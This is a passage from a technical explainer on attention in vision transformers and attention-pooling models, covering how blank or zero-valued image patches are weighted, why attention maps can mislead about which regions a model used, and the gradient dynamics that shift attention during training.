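# Attention and blank input: why models can give empty image regions little weight, and what attention maps then show

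## Attention weights, attention maps and the meanings of "blank"

Attention is an operation in neural networks that combines many vectors into one by taking a weighted average, with new weights computed for every input. It is the central part of the transformer, the design behind most current language models and many image models. Each weight lies between 0 and 1 and corresponds to a piece of the input, such as a word or a small square of an image, so researchers often draw the weights as a heatmap over the input, called an attention map. Many readers assume that the model used the bright areas and ignored the dark ones.

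That reading is less reliable for blank areas. An empty region can determine the right answer, as when the question is whether a form lacks a signature, yet a trained model may give that region almost no weight. Large image models, by contrast, often put heavy weight on empty background.

### From patches to a weighted sum

The standard attention-based image model is the vision transformer, or ViT, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. It cuts an image into square patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224 by 224 image yields 196 patches. A colour patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The model multiplies these by a learned matrix to get one vector per patch, then adds a position embedding, a learned vector that marks where the patch lies. It also places an extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. This token does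 not represent any patch, and it brings the total to 197 vectors, which the literature calls tokens or positions. The class token gathers information from the other tokens as it passes through the layers, and the final classifier uses only the class token's last state.

Every layer begins with layer normalisation, a step that rescales each token's vector to a standard size. Attention comes next. From each token the model computes a query (what the position looks for), a key (what other positions match it on) and a value (what it passes on when matched). MIT's *Transformers*, a textbook chapter, likens the arrangement to a database, where a query that matches a cell's key retrieves the cell's value. Here the retrieval is partial: every position contributes something, in proportion to how well its key matches. For a query $q$, keys $k_j$ and values $v_j$,

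$$a_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j .$$

The score of position $j$ is $q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector. The softmax function takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive attention weights that sum to 1.

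Softmax makes each position's weight depend on the scores of all positions. If three positions have scores of 2, 1 and −1, their weights are about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. Raising the first score to 4 lowers the third position's weight from 3.5% to 0.6%, even though its own score is still −1. Weights never reach exactly zero, so a weight is low only in comparison with an even split, which for 197 positions would be about 0.5% each. A weight sets only how much of a position's value vector enters the sum, so a position with a large weight and a value vector close to zero adds almost nothing.

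Each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, side by side. Each head has its own learned matrices. The layer merges the heads' outputs and adds the result to the token's existing values through a residual connection. A small network then processes each token separately. The Base version of the ViT has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

### What an attention map plots

For one head, the attention weights of a 197-token image form a table with 197 rows, one for each query. The usual map shows only the class token's row. The code published with *Investigating Vision Transformer representations* (Roy Gosthipaty and Paul, 2022) takes this row from the last layer, drops the weight that the class token gives itself, arranges the other 196 weights in a 14 by 14 grid and stretches the grid to the size of the image. A ViT-Base produces 144 class-token rows for every image, so anyone who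 draws a map has to choose among them.

The habit of plotting the last layer owes much to DINO, a method for training vision transformers without labels. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) plotted each last-layer head separately and found that different heads attend to different objects or parts of objects. They also kept the patches that together hold 60% of a head's attention and compared this mask with the true outlines of the objects, using the Jaccard similarity, which is the area two shapes share divided by the area they jointly cover. A small DINO model scored 45.9 out of 100, the same architecture trained with labels scored 27.3, and a random baseline scored 22.0. The masks in the comparison figure come from the best head of each model.

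That score measures how closely a map matches an object's outline, not whether the model's output depends on the object. The label-trained network classified 79.8% of test images correctly, even though its map outlined objects hardly better than chance. Last-layer maps are still used to find salient objects, though *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) describes the class token as noisy for this purpose.

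Other papers use "attention map" to mean other things. *Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era* (2024), a survey, defines the map as the class token's match with each patch, averaged over all heads, and its formula uses the dot products before softmax. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) combines relevance scores with gradients across the layers to produce a separate map for each class the model might predict.

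Another variant, attention rollout, addresses a defect of last-layer maps. By the last layer, attention has mixed content between tokens many times, and as the MIT chapter points out, a deep token need not represent the patch it started from. A bright square in a last-layer map therefore marks a token that may no longer carry the content of the pixels beneath it. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed tracing the weights back to the input. Their method averages the attention weights across heads in each layer, averages the resulting matrix with the identity matrix to account for the residual connection, and multiplies the matrices of all layers. The product estimates what share of each input position reaches the class token. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used rollout for the maps in the original ViT paper and concluded from them that the model attends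 to regions relevant to the classification.

Medical imaging often uses a simpler design called attention pooling, from Ilse, Tomczak and Welling's *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018). In multiple instance learning, the training label applies to a whole set of items, such as all the tiles of a tissue slide, rather than to each item. A small network gives each item a score, softmax turns the scores into weights, and the weighted sum of the items' vectors goes to the classifier. Each item gets exactly one weight, so there is no layer or head to choose, and less computation separates the weights from the output than in a transformer. For their breast cancer images, Ilse and colleagues discarded every patch in which at least 75% of the pixels were white, so the emptiest patches never received a weight.

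Colouring a map adds further distortions. Ilse and colleagues rescaled the weights so that the smallest in each image became 0 and the largest 1, and common plotting software stretches the colour range in the same way by default. If the weights in an image run from 0.004 to 0.006, the map still runs from darkest to brightest, although the patch that looks ignored has two thirds of the weight of the one that looks most important. Some maps multiply the picture by the weights instead of laying a colour over it. Ilse and colleagues did this with their patches, and the rollout code of Roy Gosthipaty and Paul does it with the whole image. Multiplying black pixels by any weight leaves them black, so a black region in such a map looks ignored even when its weight is high.

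### Three senses of "blank"

"Blank" can mean a zero input, where every number entering the model at that position is exactly zero. It can also mean a uniform region, which has no visible variation whatever its numerical value, or an uninformative position, whose content does not help predict the label. A patch of zeros is always uniform, but no other inference from one meaning to another is safe. Arguments about attention to blank regions go wrong when they switch between these meanings.

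Black and zero are the easiest pair to confuse, because a black pixel has a raw value of 0 but models rarely receive raw pixel values. The documentation for PyTorch's *vit_b_16*, a widely used model, describes the usual preprocessing for networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This preprocessing rescales each pixel to between 0 and 1, subtracts (0.485, 0.456, 0.406) from the red, green and blue channels, and divides by (0.229, 0.224, 0.225). The red channel of a black pixel becomes (0 − 0.485)/0.229, or about −2.12. The original ViT models instead take pixels scaled from −1 to 1, as Roy Gosthipaty and Paul note.

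| Preprocessing | Black becomes | White becomes | Colour that becomes zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels left between 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | Black |
| Pixels rescaled to between −1 and 1 | −1 | 1 | Mid-grey (127.5 out of 255) |
| ImageNet normalisation | (−2.12, −2.04, −1.80) | (2.25, 2.43, 2.64) | Mid-grey, about (124, 116, 104) out of 255 |

Under ImageNet normalisation, a black patch is a strong input. Its 768 numbers form a vector of length about 55, while a patch whose values had mean 0 and standard deviation 1 would have a length of about 28. Zero corresponds to a dull grey that no 8-bit colour matches exactly, though the nearest one differs by less than 0.01 in each channel. Exact zeros come mainly from software, for instance when a program pads an image to a standard size after normalising it. Many people would picture this zero padding as black, and some loosely call it that, but the model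 receives the same values as it would for the grey. If the program pads with black before normalising, the border comes out at (−2.12, −2.04, −1.80). Black pixels are zero inputs only if they stay on the 0 to 1 scale. PyTorch's developers warn that no standard preprocessing exists and that it can differ even between versions of one model's weights, so nobody can tell from a picture alone which of its regions are zero.

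Even a patch of exact zeros does not reach the attention step as a zero vector. In PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.vision_transformer*, the model projects the patch with a learned bias, adds the position embedding, and applies layer normalisation before it forms any key.

Whether a position is informative depends on the task and can't be determined from its input values or appearance alone. If a model has to report whether someone ticked a box on a scanned form, an empty box determines the answer, even though it is uniformly white with input values above 2. A densely printed paragraph that appears on every copy of the form varies greatly from pixel to pixel but doesn't help predict the answer. A black border around a photograph is usually uninformative too, but it would become informative if one camera left wider borders than another and the two cameras photographed different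 kinds of subject.

### Two inferences from a map, and what "used" means

Readers of attention maps infer that the model used the regions with high weight and did not use the regions with low weight. Both inferences assume that attention weights measure importance, and respectable sources say that they do. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (Brauwers and Frasincar, 2022) calls each weight "a direct indication of how important each feature vector is" relative to the others. Roy Gosthipaty and Paul write that the weights "determine which part of the image is important". If weights measure importance directly, the inference about dark, low-weight regions is as justified as the one about bright, high-weight regions.

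A high attention weight may not show that a position's content matters, because some positions, known as attention sinks, draw a large share of the weight from many queries largely regardless of their content. Low weight can also mislead, because a region may still affect the output in ways that the plotted row does not show, such as through an earlier layer or another head, or by not competing for the weight.

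Testing either one requires a definition of "used" that does not refer to attention, such as a causal one. In the causal sense, a model used a region of an image if changing only that region changes the model's output, and the size of the change measures how much the model used it. Use in this sense is specific to one model and one output. It differs from informativeness, which is a property of the data, so a model can fail to use an informative region.

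Abnar and Zuidema applied a test of this kind to text. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. Then they replaced the words one at a time with a marker for "unknown word" and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Over 2,000 sentences, the class token's raw weights in the final layer had an average rank correlation of only 0.29 with these effects. The spread of ±0.39 implies that the correlation was around zero or negative for a fair number of sentences. Rollout reached 0.71 on the same network. How well attention appears to show which inputs a model uses therefore depends partly on how the map is computed.

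The causal definition does not specify what should replace an image region, and for blank regions this choice can decide the result. A common way to delete a region is to overwrite it with zeros, which represent grey under ImageNet normalisation. This shifts a black region by about two standard deviations in every channel but changes almost nothing in a region that was already that grey. The grey region would therefore appear unused in the test whether or not the model used it.

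## Theory: how a zero-valued input is scored

A single attention layer with one learned query is the simplest setting in which to follow a patch of zeros. The query is a vector of trained parameters and is the same for every image. The class token's query in a ViT's first layer is one example, because the class token enters that layer as the same vector every time.

### A score of zero and a value of zero

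Suppose at first that the model has no position embeddings, no normalisation and no biases, which are learned constants that a layer adds after multiplying by its matrix. A patch $x_j$ of 768 numbers becomes a token $E x_j$, and the token becomes a key $W_K E x_j$ and a value $W_V E x_j$, where $E$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices. The score is then

$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot W_K E x_j}{\sqrt d} = u \cdot x_j, \qquad u = \frac{E^\top W_K^\top q}{\sqrt d}.$$

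Training affects the score only through the vector $u$, which holds one weight for each pixel value in the patch. The score is the weighted sum of those pixel values. If they are all zero, the score and the value vector are both zero, whatever the model has learned.

The exponential of 0 is 1, so a zero patch adds exactly 1 to the softmax denominator and nothing to the weighted sum. Miller (2023) describes the same behaviour in language models in *Attention Is Off By One*, a blog post that proposes a change to softmax. A zero vector placed before the text should pass through the network unchanged and add 1 to every denominator, if the network adds no bias or position encoding. PyTorch's attention module can deliberately produce this effect with its `add_zero_attn` setting, which appends a position whose key and value are all zeros.

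The weight a blank patch gets from its score of 0 depends on the other patches' scores. A blank gets about a twentieth of the weight of a content patch that scores 3, and about 20 times the weight of one that scores −3. Training cannot change the blank's own score, which contributes no gradient to $u$, so the blank's weight changes only when other patches' scores change.

### Biases that cancel

Real models usually have biases, and it might seem that a bias would give the blank a score of its own. A key bias $b_K$ does turn the blank's key from zero into $b_K$. But it adds the same vector to every other key too, so every score rises by the same amount, $q \cdot b_K/\sqrt d$. Softmax ignores a shift of this kind, because the common factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator:

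$$\frac{e^{s_j + c}}{\sum_m e^{s_m + c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{s_j}}{e^c \sum_m e^{s_m}} = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}.$$

Scores of 12, 11 and 9 thus give the same weights as scores of 2, 1 and −1.

Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023) proved this cancellation in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* and checked it on trained language models. When they replaced all the key biases in versions of RoBERTa-large with random numbers between −5 and 5, accuracy on a sentiment task stayed at 96.44%. Replacing the query biases in the same way lowered accuracy to 70.07%, and replacing the value biases lowered it to 49.08%, about chance level.

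The patch embedding, which turns pixels into tokens, has a bias $b$. If no normalisation comes between the embedding and the keys, this bias adds $W_K b$ to every key and cancels for the same reason.

Value biases affect the output but do not distinguish a blank input from any other. They add the same constant to every value vector, and because the attention weights sum to 1, they add that constant to the output exactly once, whatever the individual weights are. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, shows that the value biases merge with the bias of the layer's output step, so training can determine only their combined effect.

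A query bias matters in ordinary self-attention, where each token computes its own query, and it matters most when the token is blank. Without a query bias, a zero patch has a query of zero, so it gives every position a score of 0 and takes an even average of the whole image. With a query bias, its query is the bias alone. The usual map of the class token's attention doesn't show any of this.

### What a linear score can rank first

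Finding an empty box on a form requires a score that is highest when the patch is empty. The score $u \cdot x$ doesn't meet this requirement. An empty patch, with all values zero, scores 0, and reversing the sign of every number in a patch reverses the sign of its score. So if a patch $x$ scores −2, the patch $-x$ scores 2, which is higher than the empty patch's score.

Content patches can outscore a blank even when they don't come in exact opposites. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2023) proves the general result that if a key lies strictly inside the convex hull of the other keys (the region formed by all their weighted averages), no nonzero query can give it the highest score. If a blank's key is zero and zero is a weighted average of the content keys, then the same weighted average of their scores is also zero, so at least one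 content patch scores at least as high as the blank.

Softmax can also limit the weight a blank patch gets. If the content patches in an image average to zero, their scores do too, and because the exponential curve bends upwards, the exponentials of those scores average at least 1. With $n$ patches in total, the denominator is at least $n$, so no blank patch can get more than an even share of the weight, $1/n$. In a 196-patch image, that is about 0.5%.

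Whether content patches surround zero depends on whether they come from one image or many. Surrounding zero in all 768 dimensions takes at least 769 points, so the other 195 patches of one image cannot do it, and a $u$ tailored to that image could rank its blank first. But a learned query has to work for every image, and the patches of a large photo collection probably do surround zero, because they include lighter and darker versions of many patterns. Brody and colleagues also expect the restriction to matter less in large models, because a key with many dimensions is less likely to lie inside the hull of the others.

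The restriction does not apply when pixels are never negative, as with white ink on a black page and pixel values left between 0 and 1. Every inked patch then contains only zeros and positive numbers, which puts the blank at a corner of the space. If every entry of $u$ is negative, all inked patches score below zero and the blank scores highest. With four inked patches at −3 and one blank at 0, the blank gets 83% of the weight. Its value vector is still zero, so its only effect is to shorten the output to 17% of the inked patches' average.

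The same reasoning covers any blank whose colour is at either end of the pixel range. Under ImageNet normalisation, black has the lowest possible value in every channel and white the highest, so a linear score can rank an all-black or all-white patch first. It cannot reliably give the top score to a patch of the mid-grey that corresponds to zero, because content can be lighter or darker. An empty box on white paper is therefore easier for such a layer to pick out than a border of zero padding.

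### How the number of blanks changes the output

Now suppose a query gives each of four inked patches a score of 3, while the blanks stay at 0. One image is a 4 by 4 grid with 12 blanks, and the other is a 14 by 14 grid with 192. Each inked patch adds $e^3 \approx 20.1$ to the denominator and each blank adds 1.

| | 12 blanks | 192 blanks |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax denominator | 92.3 | 272.3 |
| Weight of each inked patch | 21.8% | 7.4% |
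| Weight of each blank | 1.1% | 0.37% |
| Weight of all blanks together | 13% | 70% |
| Output, as a fraction of the inked patches' average | 0.870 | 0.295 |

In both images an inked patch has 20 times the weight of a blank. With the usual stretched colour range, a heatmap shows both images in the same two colours, bright for ink and dark for blanks. The output of the second image is nevertheless only about a third as long. In general,

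$$\text{output} = \frac{A}{A + n_0}\,\bar v,$$

where $A$ is the sum of the exponentials over the inked patches, $n_0$ is the number of blanks and $\bar v$ is the weighted average of the inked patches' values.

A classifier can turn this difference in length into a different answer. Suppose its learned weights turn the full inked average into a score of 5, and it then subtracts 2.5 from the score and applies a sigmoid to get a probability. The image with 12 blanks gets a probability of 0.86 and the one with 192 gets 0.26. The blanks together change the decision, but each one has little effect. Removing one of the 192 raises the output fraction only from 0.295 to 0.296.

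*Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding* (2026) describes the same dilution in models that receive old video frames along with recent ones. The old frames take more attention from the present scene when there are more of them and when they resemble it more closely. The analysis uses the ratio of the average exponentiated score of an added token to that of an existing one. In the ink example this ratio is about 0.05, and there are 48 blanks for every inked patch. The product is 2.39, so the inked patches' share of attention is again 1/(1 + 2.39), or 0.295.

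High scores for the ink only delay the dilution of its attention weight. If scores stay within fixed limits, every weight shrinks towards zero as the input grows. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves a result of this kind for transformers whose tokens come from a fixed vocabulary.

Miller's proposed change uses this effect by adding a permanent 1 to the softmax denominator, which is equivalent to having one blank always present. This allows an attention head to produce an output near zero when its contribution would not be useful. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) proves that the extra term reduces the total weight on the real tokens but preserves their relative shares. Blanks in an image affect the inked patches in the same way, so a map of relative brightness cannot show the reduction.

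The output does not reliably indicate how many blanks there were. Zhang and Xie (2019), in *Improving Attention Mechanism in Graph Neural Networks via Cardinality Preservation*, prove that an attention average cannot distinguish two sets that contain the same items in the same proportions. Eight inked patches with 24 blanks would give the same output as four with 12, if all the inked patches were identical. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) shows that without position encodings and causal masking, which hides later tokens from earlier ones, the strings "10" and "1100" lead to the same representation.

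Ilse and colleagues made their pooling weights sum to 1 so that the result would not depend on the size of the set. In the ink example, this holds when every kind of item in the set increases by the same factor, but adding only blanks changes the result.

As a remedy, Zhang and Xie added information about the size of the set. They tested it on an artificial task, deciding whether a node in a graph belongs to a triangle. Ordinary attention reached 78.4% accuracy, and a version that also added a scaled sum of the neighbours' vectors reached 91.3%.

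A model can recover an exact count from an attention average, but only with a wide enough network. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) study a token that attends only to copies of itself in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* Each copy's weight is one divided by the number of copies, so a later network has to invert that fraction. They prove that this network's width must grow in proportion to the input length to tell the counts apart. Separating 12 blanks from 192 takes far less precision, but the length of the output may still not distinguish them, because 12 blanks beside four inked patches that score 0.23 would shorten it as much as 192 blanks do when those patches score 3.

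### Position embeddings: attending to a place

A position embedding $p_j$ gives a blank patch a score that depends on where it lies. The token becomes $E x_j + p_j$, and the score becomes

$$s_j = u \cdot x_j + g \cdot p_j, \qquad g = \frac{W_K^\top q}{\sqrt d}.$$

For a zero patch, only the second term remains. Suppose the signature box on a form always falls on the same patch, and training has made $g \cdot p_j$ equal to 5 there and 0 everywhere else. If ink doesn't affect the scores, the box gets 43% of the attention weight among 196 patches, whether or not anyone has signed it.

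The score still cannot single out empty patches, because at any given place a patch with content $x$ and an empty patch differ in score by $u \cdot x$, the same linear term as before. But an empty box passes on the value vector $W_V p_j$ and a signed one passes on $W_V(Ex_j + p_j)$, so a later layer can separate the two cases. The model can therefore detect a missing signature while giving the box the same weight on every form. Its attention map would then show a bright square whether or not the box was signed, and would not show which case led to which answer.

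*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) examines whether position or content drives attention in a trained vision transformer. It splits each patch's vector into a positional part and a content part, then breaks the match between queries and keys into pairs of directions and checks which part each pair responds to.

*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in a model that controls a simulated robot. The model processes images from three cameras with SigLIP, a pretrained vision transformer that produces 256 tokens per camera. The team plotted the attention from the tokens that represent the robot's actions to the images. The same few cells received high attention in all three cameras and in every frame, and the average maps of different episodes correlated at 0.97.

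The team traced the pattern to SigLIP's position embeddings. The embeddings had an average length of 22, but one cell's had a length of 313, mostly because of a single entry. The 12 cells with the most attention received 31.9% of all attention to the images, while an even split would have given them less than 5%.

The team first added register tokens, which are extra empty tokens that give a model somewhere else to direct attention. Early in training, the registers had changed little and the bright cells remained. The team then initialised the registers with the embeddings of the brightest cells, and replaced each of those embeddings with the average of its neighbours. After that, the maps followed the objects and the robot's grippers.

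The change in the maps supports the diagnosis, although the published before-and-after maps come from different tasks and use different colour scales. The team did not test the changes separately. It found that they made debugging easier, but found no evidence that they made the robot more successful.

### Layer normalisation: making blankness readable

Layer normalisation removes the restriction on ranking a blank first, because its effect on a patch depends on how much content the patch holds. It subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so every token in a ViT-Base has a length of √768, or about 28, before any learned rescaling.

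In *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024) point out that this normalisation divides all parts of a token by the same length, so the other parts come out larger when the content part is small. A blank patch has no content part, so its normalised token consists only of the patch-embedding bias and the position embedding.

The patch-embedding bias therefore stops cancelling. Write $r$ for the sum of the bias and the position embedding, and $c$ for the content part, with the mean already removed from both. A query that points along $r$ now gives a score proportional to

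$$\frac{r \cdot (r + c)}{|r|\,|r + c|},$$

which is the cosine of the angle between $r$ and the whole token. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when there is no content. The only content that can equal it points exactly along $r$. A blank can thus outrank content that varies in almost every direction, which the plain linear score could not achieve.

Suppose $r$ has length 1 for every patch, and the content of every non-blank patch has length 3 and is at right angles to $r$. Before normalisation, every token has the same component along $r$, so a query that measures this component gives a single blank among 196 patches the same 0.5% of the weight as any other patch. After normalisation, the cosine with $r$ is 1 for the blank and 0.32 for the rest. If the attention scores are 6 times these cosines, the blank gets 24% of the weight.

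Brody and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using geometry. Normalisation rescales all keys to the same distance from the origin, so none of them can lie inside the convex hull of the others. In a small four-layer language model trained without the rescaling step, between 32% and 51% of the keys in each layer could never get the highest score, whereas every key could when the step was included. A token of exact zeros cannot be rescaled this way because its length is zero. Software normally adds a tiny constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, so the token stays at zero. Normalisation can therefore make a blank readable only if the model has first added a bias or a position embedding.

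The blank's value vector also stops being zero, because the model computes it from the same normalised token. In the image with 192 blanks, their combined 70% of the weight would then reduce the ink's contribution and also pull the output towards the vector that blank patches share.

The shared divisor may also help explain why the robot's attention to the brightest cells did not depend on what was in them. Content of ordinary size makes up only a small part of the normalised token when the position embedding has a length of 313.

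Only experiments can show how strongly trained image models rely on this mechanism. Menary and colleagues treat the interference between parts as a nuisance that training has to control. In transformers they trained to add numbers, about 90% of token lengths stayed within 20% of the typical length. A vision model with token lengths this even would have little of this signal to use.

### Scores that can peak at zero

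From the second layer onwards, a transformer can score blank tokens more directly, because the small network in each layer can compute how much content a token holds. Consider two units that respond to the same feature $z$ with opposite signs, each of which turns negative numbers into zero. Their sum is the absolute value of $z$, which is smallest when the feature is absent. If the network writes the negative of this sum into an entry of the token, the next attention layer can use it in an ordinary linear score. The construction also works with the smoother function that ViTs use in place of this cut-off.

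Trained models do compute properties in this way and then attend to them. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) examines OpenCLIP, a vision transformer in which a few patches develop unusually long vectors and draw much of the class token's attention. A few neurons in the small networks respond to these patches, wherever they are in the image, and produce the long vectors. The heavy attention follows in the next layer. Patches with long vectors need not be blank, so the paper supports this mechanism but doesn't show that the model detects blank patches.

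Attention pooling has no earlier attention layers to prepare the ground, but the scoring function of Ilse and colleagues is not linear. The simpler of their two versions passes an item's vector $h$ through a learned matrix, applies the tanh function, which squeezes numbers into the range from −1 to 1, and takes a weighted sum. Since $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, opposite vectors still get opposite scores, and a zero vector cannot outrank both. The other version multiplies each tanh by a gate between 0 and 1:

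$$s(h) = w \cdot \big(\tanh(Vh) \odot \sigma(Uh)\big).$$

Here $V$, $U$ and $w$ are learned, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Ilse and colleagues added the gate because tanh is almost a straight line for inputs between −1 and 1, which could limit what the score can express. It also happens to allow a peak at zero. Take two units that receive the same feature as $z$ and $-z$, and give both the weight $-c$. Their combined score is

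$$-c\,\big[\tanh(z)\,\sigma(z) + \tanh(-z)\,\sigma(-z)\big] = -c\,\tanh(z)\,\tanh(z/2).$$

The two tanh factors always have the same sign, so for positive $c$ the score is 0 when the feature is absent and negative otherwise. With $c = 5$, a feature value of 2 or −2 scores −3.7, so a blank gets 39 times as much weight as an input with either value. Each pair of units covers one direction of content. Ilse and colleagues tried networks with 64, 128 or 256 units, enough for 32, 64 or 128 pairs, but the algebra doesn't show whether training would produce any.

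A blank tile may not be a zero vector at the attention step, because a separate network with its own biases first turns each tile into a vector $h$. If its $h$ is zero, the tile adds nothing to the pooled sum even when it gets nearly all the weight, because the sum weights the $h$ vectors directly.

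## Theory: why training moves attention towards informative positions

Training adjusts a model's parameters by gradient descent, which computes how a small change in each parameter would change the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's output is. It then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In an attention layer, this calculation runs through the scores, which explains why informative positions gain attention weight and why a patch of zeros is a special case.

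### The gradient on a score

For one query with attention weights $a_j$ and values $v_j$, the output is $o = \sum_j a_j v_j$. The error vector $\delta = \partial L/\partial o$ is the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to this output. Moving the output slightly along $\delta$ raises the loss, so the alignment $b_j = \delta \cdot v_j$ is positive if adding a little more of $v_j$ to the output would raise the loss and negative if it would lower it.

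Now raise the score $s_j$ by a tiny amount $h$. Softmax increases $a_j$ by $a_j(1-a_j)h$ and reduces every other weight $a_m$ by $a_m a_j h$. Added up, these changes move the output by $a_j(v_j - o)h$, a short step towards $v_j$. The effect on the loss is the alignment of that step with the error vector, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = a_j\,(b_j - \bar b), \qquad \bar b = \sum_m a_m b_m = \delta \cdot o .$$

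Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) derive the gradient in this form in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*. Litman (2025) proves the same formula with the sign reversed in *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport*, and notes that the term in brackets is known in reinforcement learning as an advantage, meaning how much better one choice does than the current average.

Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so a score rises only if its value helps more than the weighted average of all the values does. Suppose three patches have these weights and alignments, which average −0.7:

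| Patch | Weight | Alignment with the error | Gradient on the score | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.5 | −2 | −0.65 | Rises |
| Misleading | 0.3 | 1 | 0.51 | Falls |
| Blank, with a zero value | 0.2 | 0 | 0.14 | Falls |

Training pushes the blank's score down because the average value helps, while the blank merely does no harm. If the third patch had an alignment of −0.5 instead, it would help a little, but training would still push its score down because the average would then be −0.8. The gradients in the table sum to zero, as they always do for one query, because softmax can only move weight between positions.

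### When a zero value gets an upward push

For a zero value the formula reduces to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_0} = -a_0\,(\delta \cdot o).$$

This is negative, and training therefore raises the score, only when $\delta \cdot o$ is positive. In that case, shrinking the whole output towards zero would lower the loss, and a zero value can only shrink the output.

The example classifier gave "yes" a probability of 0.86 for the image with four inked patches and 12 blanks. If "yes" is correct, a longer output would lower the loss, so training pushes attention to every blank down. If the correct answer is "no", the ink has led to the wrong answer, and training pushes attention to every blank up. With the usual cross-entropy loss, this upward push is about six times as strong as the downward push would have been, because the error is larger.

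### Why a zero input passes nothing on

A score is not a free parameter. Training can change it only through the query, the key matrix and whatever produces the tokens. If $t_j$ is the token that enters the layer and $k_j$ its key, the gradients that Agarwal and colleagues derive take this form for one query:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial q} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_j \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j}\,k_j, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_K} = \sum_j \frac{\partial L}{\partial k_j}\,t_j^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_V} = \sum_j \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j}\,t_j^\top .$$

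In a layer without biases, position embeddings or normalisation, a patch of zeros has a zero token and a zero key. Its term in all three sums is therefore zero, however large the gradient with respect to its score. In self-attention, the gradient of the query matrix also contains the token as a factor, so the blank patch adds nothing to that gradient either.

Blanks still influence training through the average $\bar b$. Suppose the four inked patches are identical and helpful. Without blanks, each one equals the average, so the gradient on every score is zero. Blanks move the average towards zero, which makes the inked patches more helpful than average. Training then raises their scores, and this reduces the blanks' weight. With 192 blanks, the gradient on each inked patch's score is nearly twice as large as with 12, for the same error vector. If the inked patches are misleading, the blanks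 gain weight because training lowers the inked patches' scores.

This argument requires the blank patch's pixel values to be exactly zero. A black patch is not zero after ImageNet normalisation, so it can contribute a large gradient. In a standard ViT, even a patch of zeros can affect the query, key and value matrices through the bias and position embedding added to it. But in a full transformer of any depth, a patch of zeros still contributes no gradient to the matrix that turns pixels into tokens, because that gradient has the pixel values as a factor. Any response to the blank patch must therefore come from later parameters, or from the bias and position embedding.

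### Small weights learn slowly

Because the score gradient includes the factor $a_j$, it is small for a position with little weight, even if that position's value would help a great deal. In the ink example, a blank has a twentieth of an inked patch's weight, so its score gets a twentieth of the gradient for the same advantage over the average.

*Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism* (Sakamoto and Sato, 2025) describes a related effect for whole training examples. An example's influence on the attention parameters scales with $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the weight of its relevant token. The product is 0.25 at a weight of 50% and about 0.005 at 0.5%, so an example whose relevant token gets almost no attention does little to correct the mistake. The product is just as small when the weight is close to 1, but then attention is already on the relevant token.

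Values with low weight also change slowly, since the gradient on $v_j$ from one query is $a_j\delta$. Agarwal and colleagues describe the resulting feedback loop, in which a helpful value gains weight, receives a larger share of the error signal, and becomes more helpful when it is updated. In a real layer all values come from one shared matrix, so the loop favours kinds of patches rather than single patches. A kind of patch that is slightly useful at the start can end up with much more weight than one that would have been equally useful later.

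The loop cannot start until the values carry some information about the answer. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, prove this for the simple task of deciding whether a particular symbol occurs anywhere in a word of random length. Half of the words contain the symbol, and the model has one attention head and a linear output. They start from uniform attention, take one gradient step on the attention scores and then train the output fully. For any alphabet of at least nine symbols and any initial output weights, this schedule fails for at least one choice of target symbol. When the output weights start at zero, it fails because every alignment is zero and the gradient step leaves the attention uniform.

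Reversing the order solves the task, with one training step on the output, one on the attention, and then full training of the output. In the paper's simulations, ordinary training of both parts together follows the same order. The output weight of the target symbol first becomes larger than the others, and the attention then shifts towards that symbol.

### Proofs that attention concentrates

*A Theoretical Understanding of Shallow Vision Transformers* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) contains an early proof for image models. In its data, every patch has length 1 and is a noisy copy of one of several fixed patterns. An image's label depends on which of two particular patterns has more copies in the image, and the other patterns don't affect it. The model has one attention head followed by a small network. Li and colleagues assume that the model starts partly trained, with nearly perpendicular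 keys, queries and values for different patterns. They also assume that the more common of the two label patterns outnumbers the other by a sufficient margin on average.

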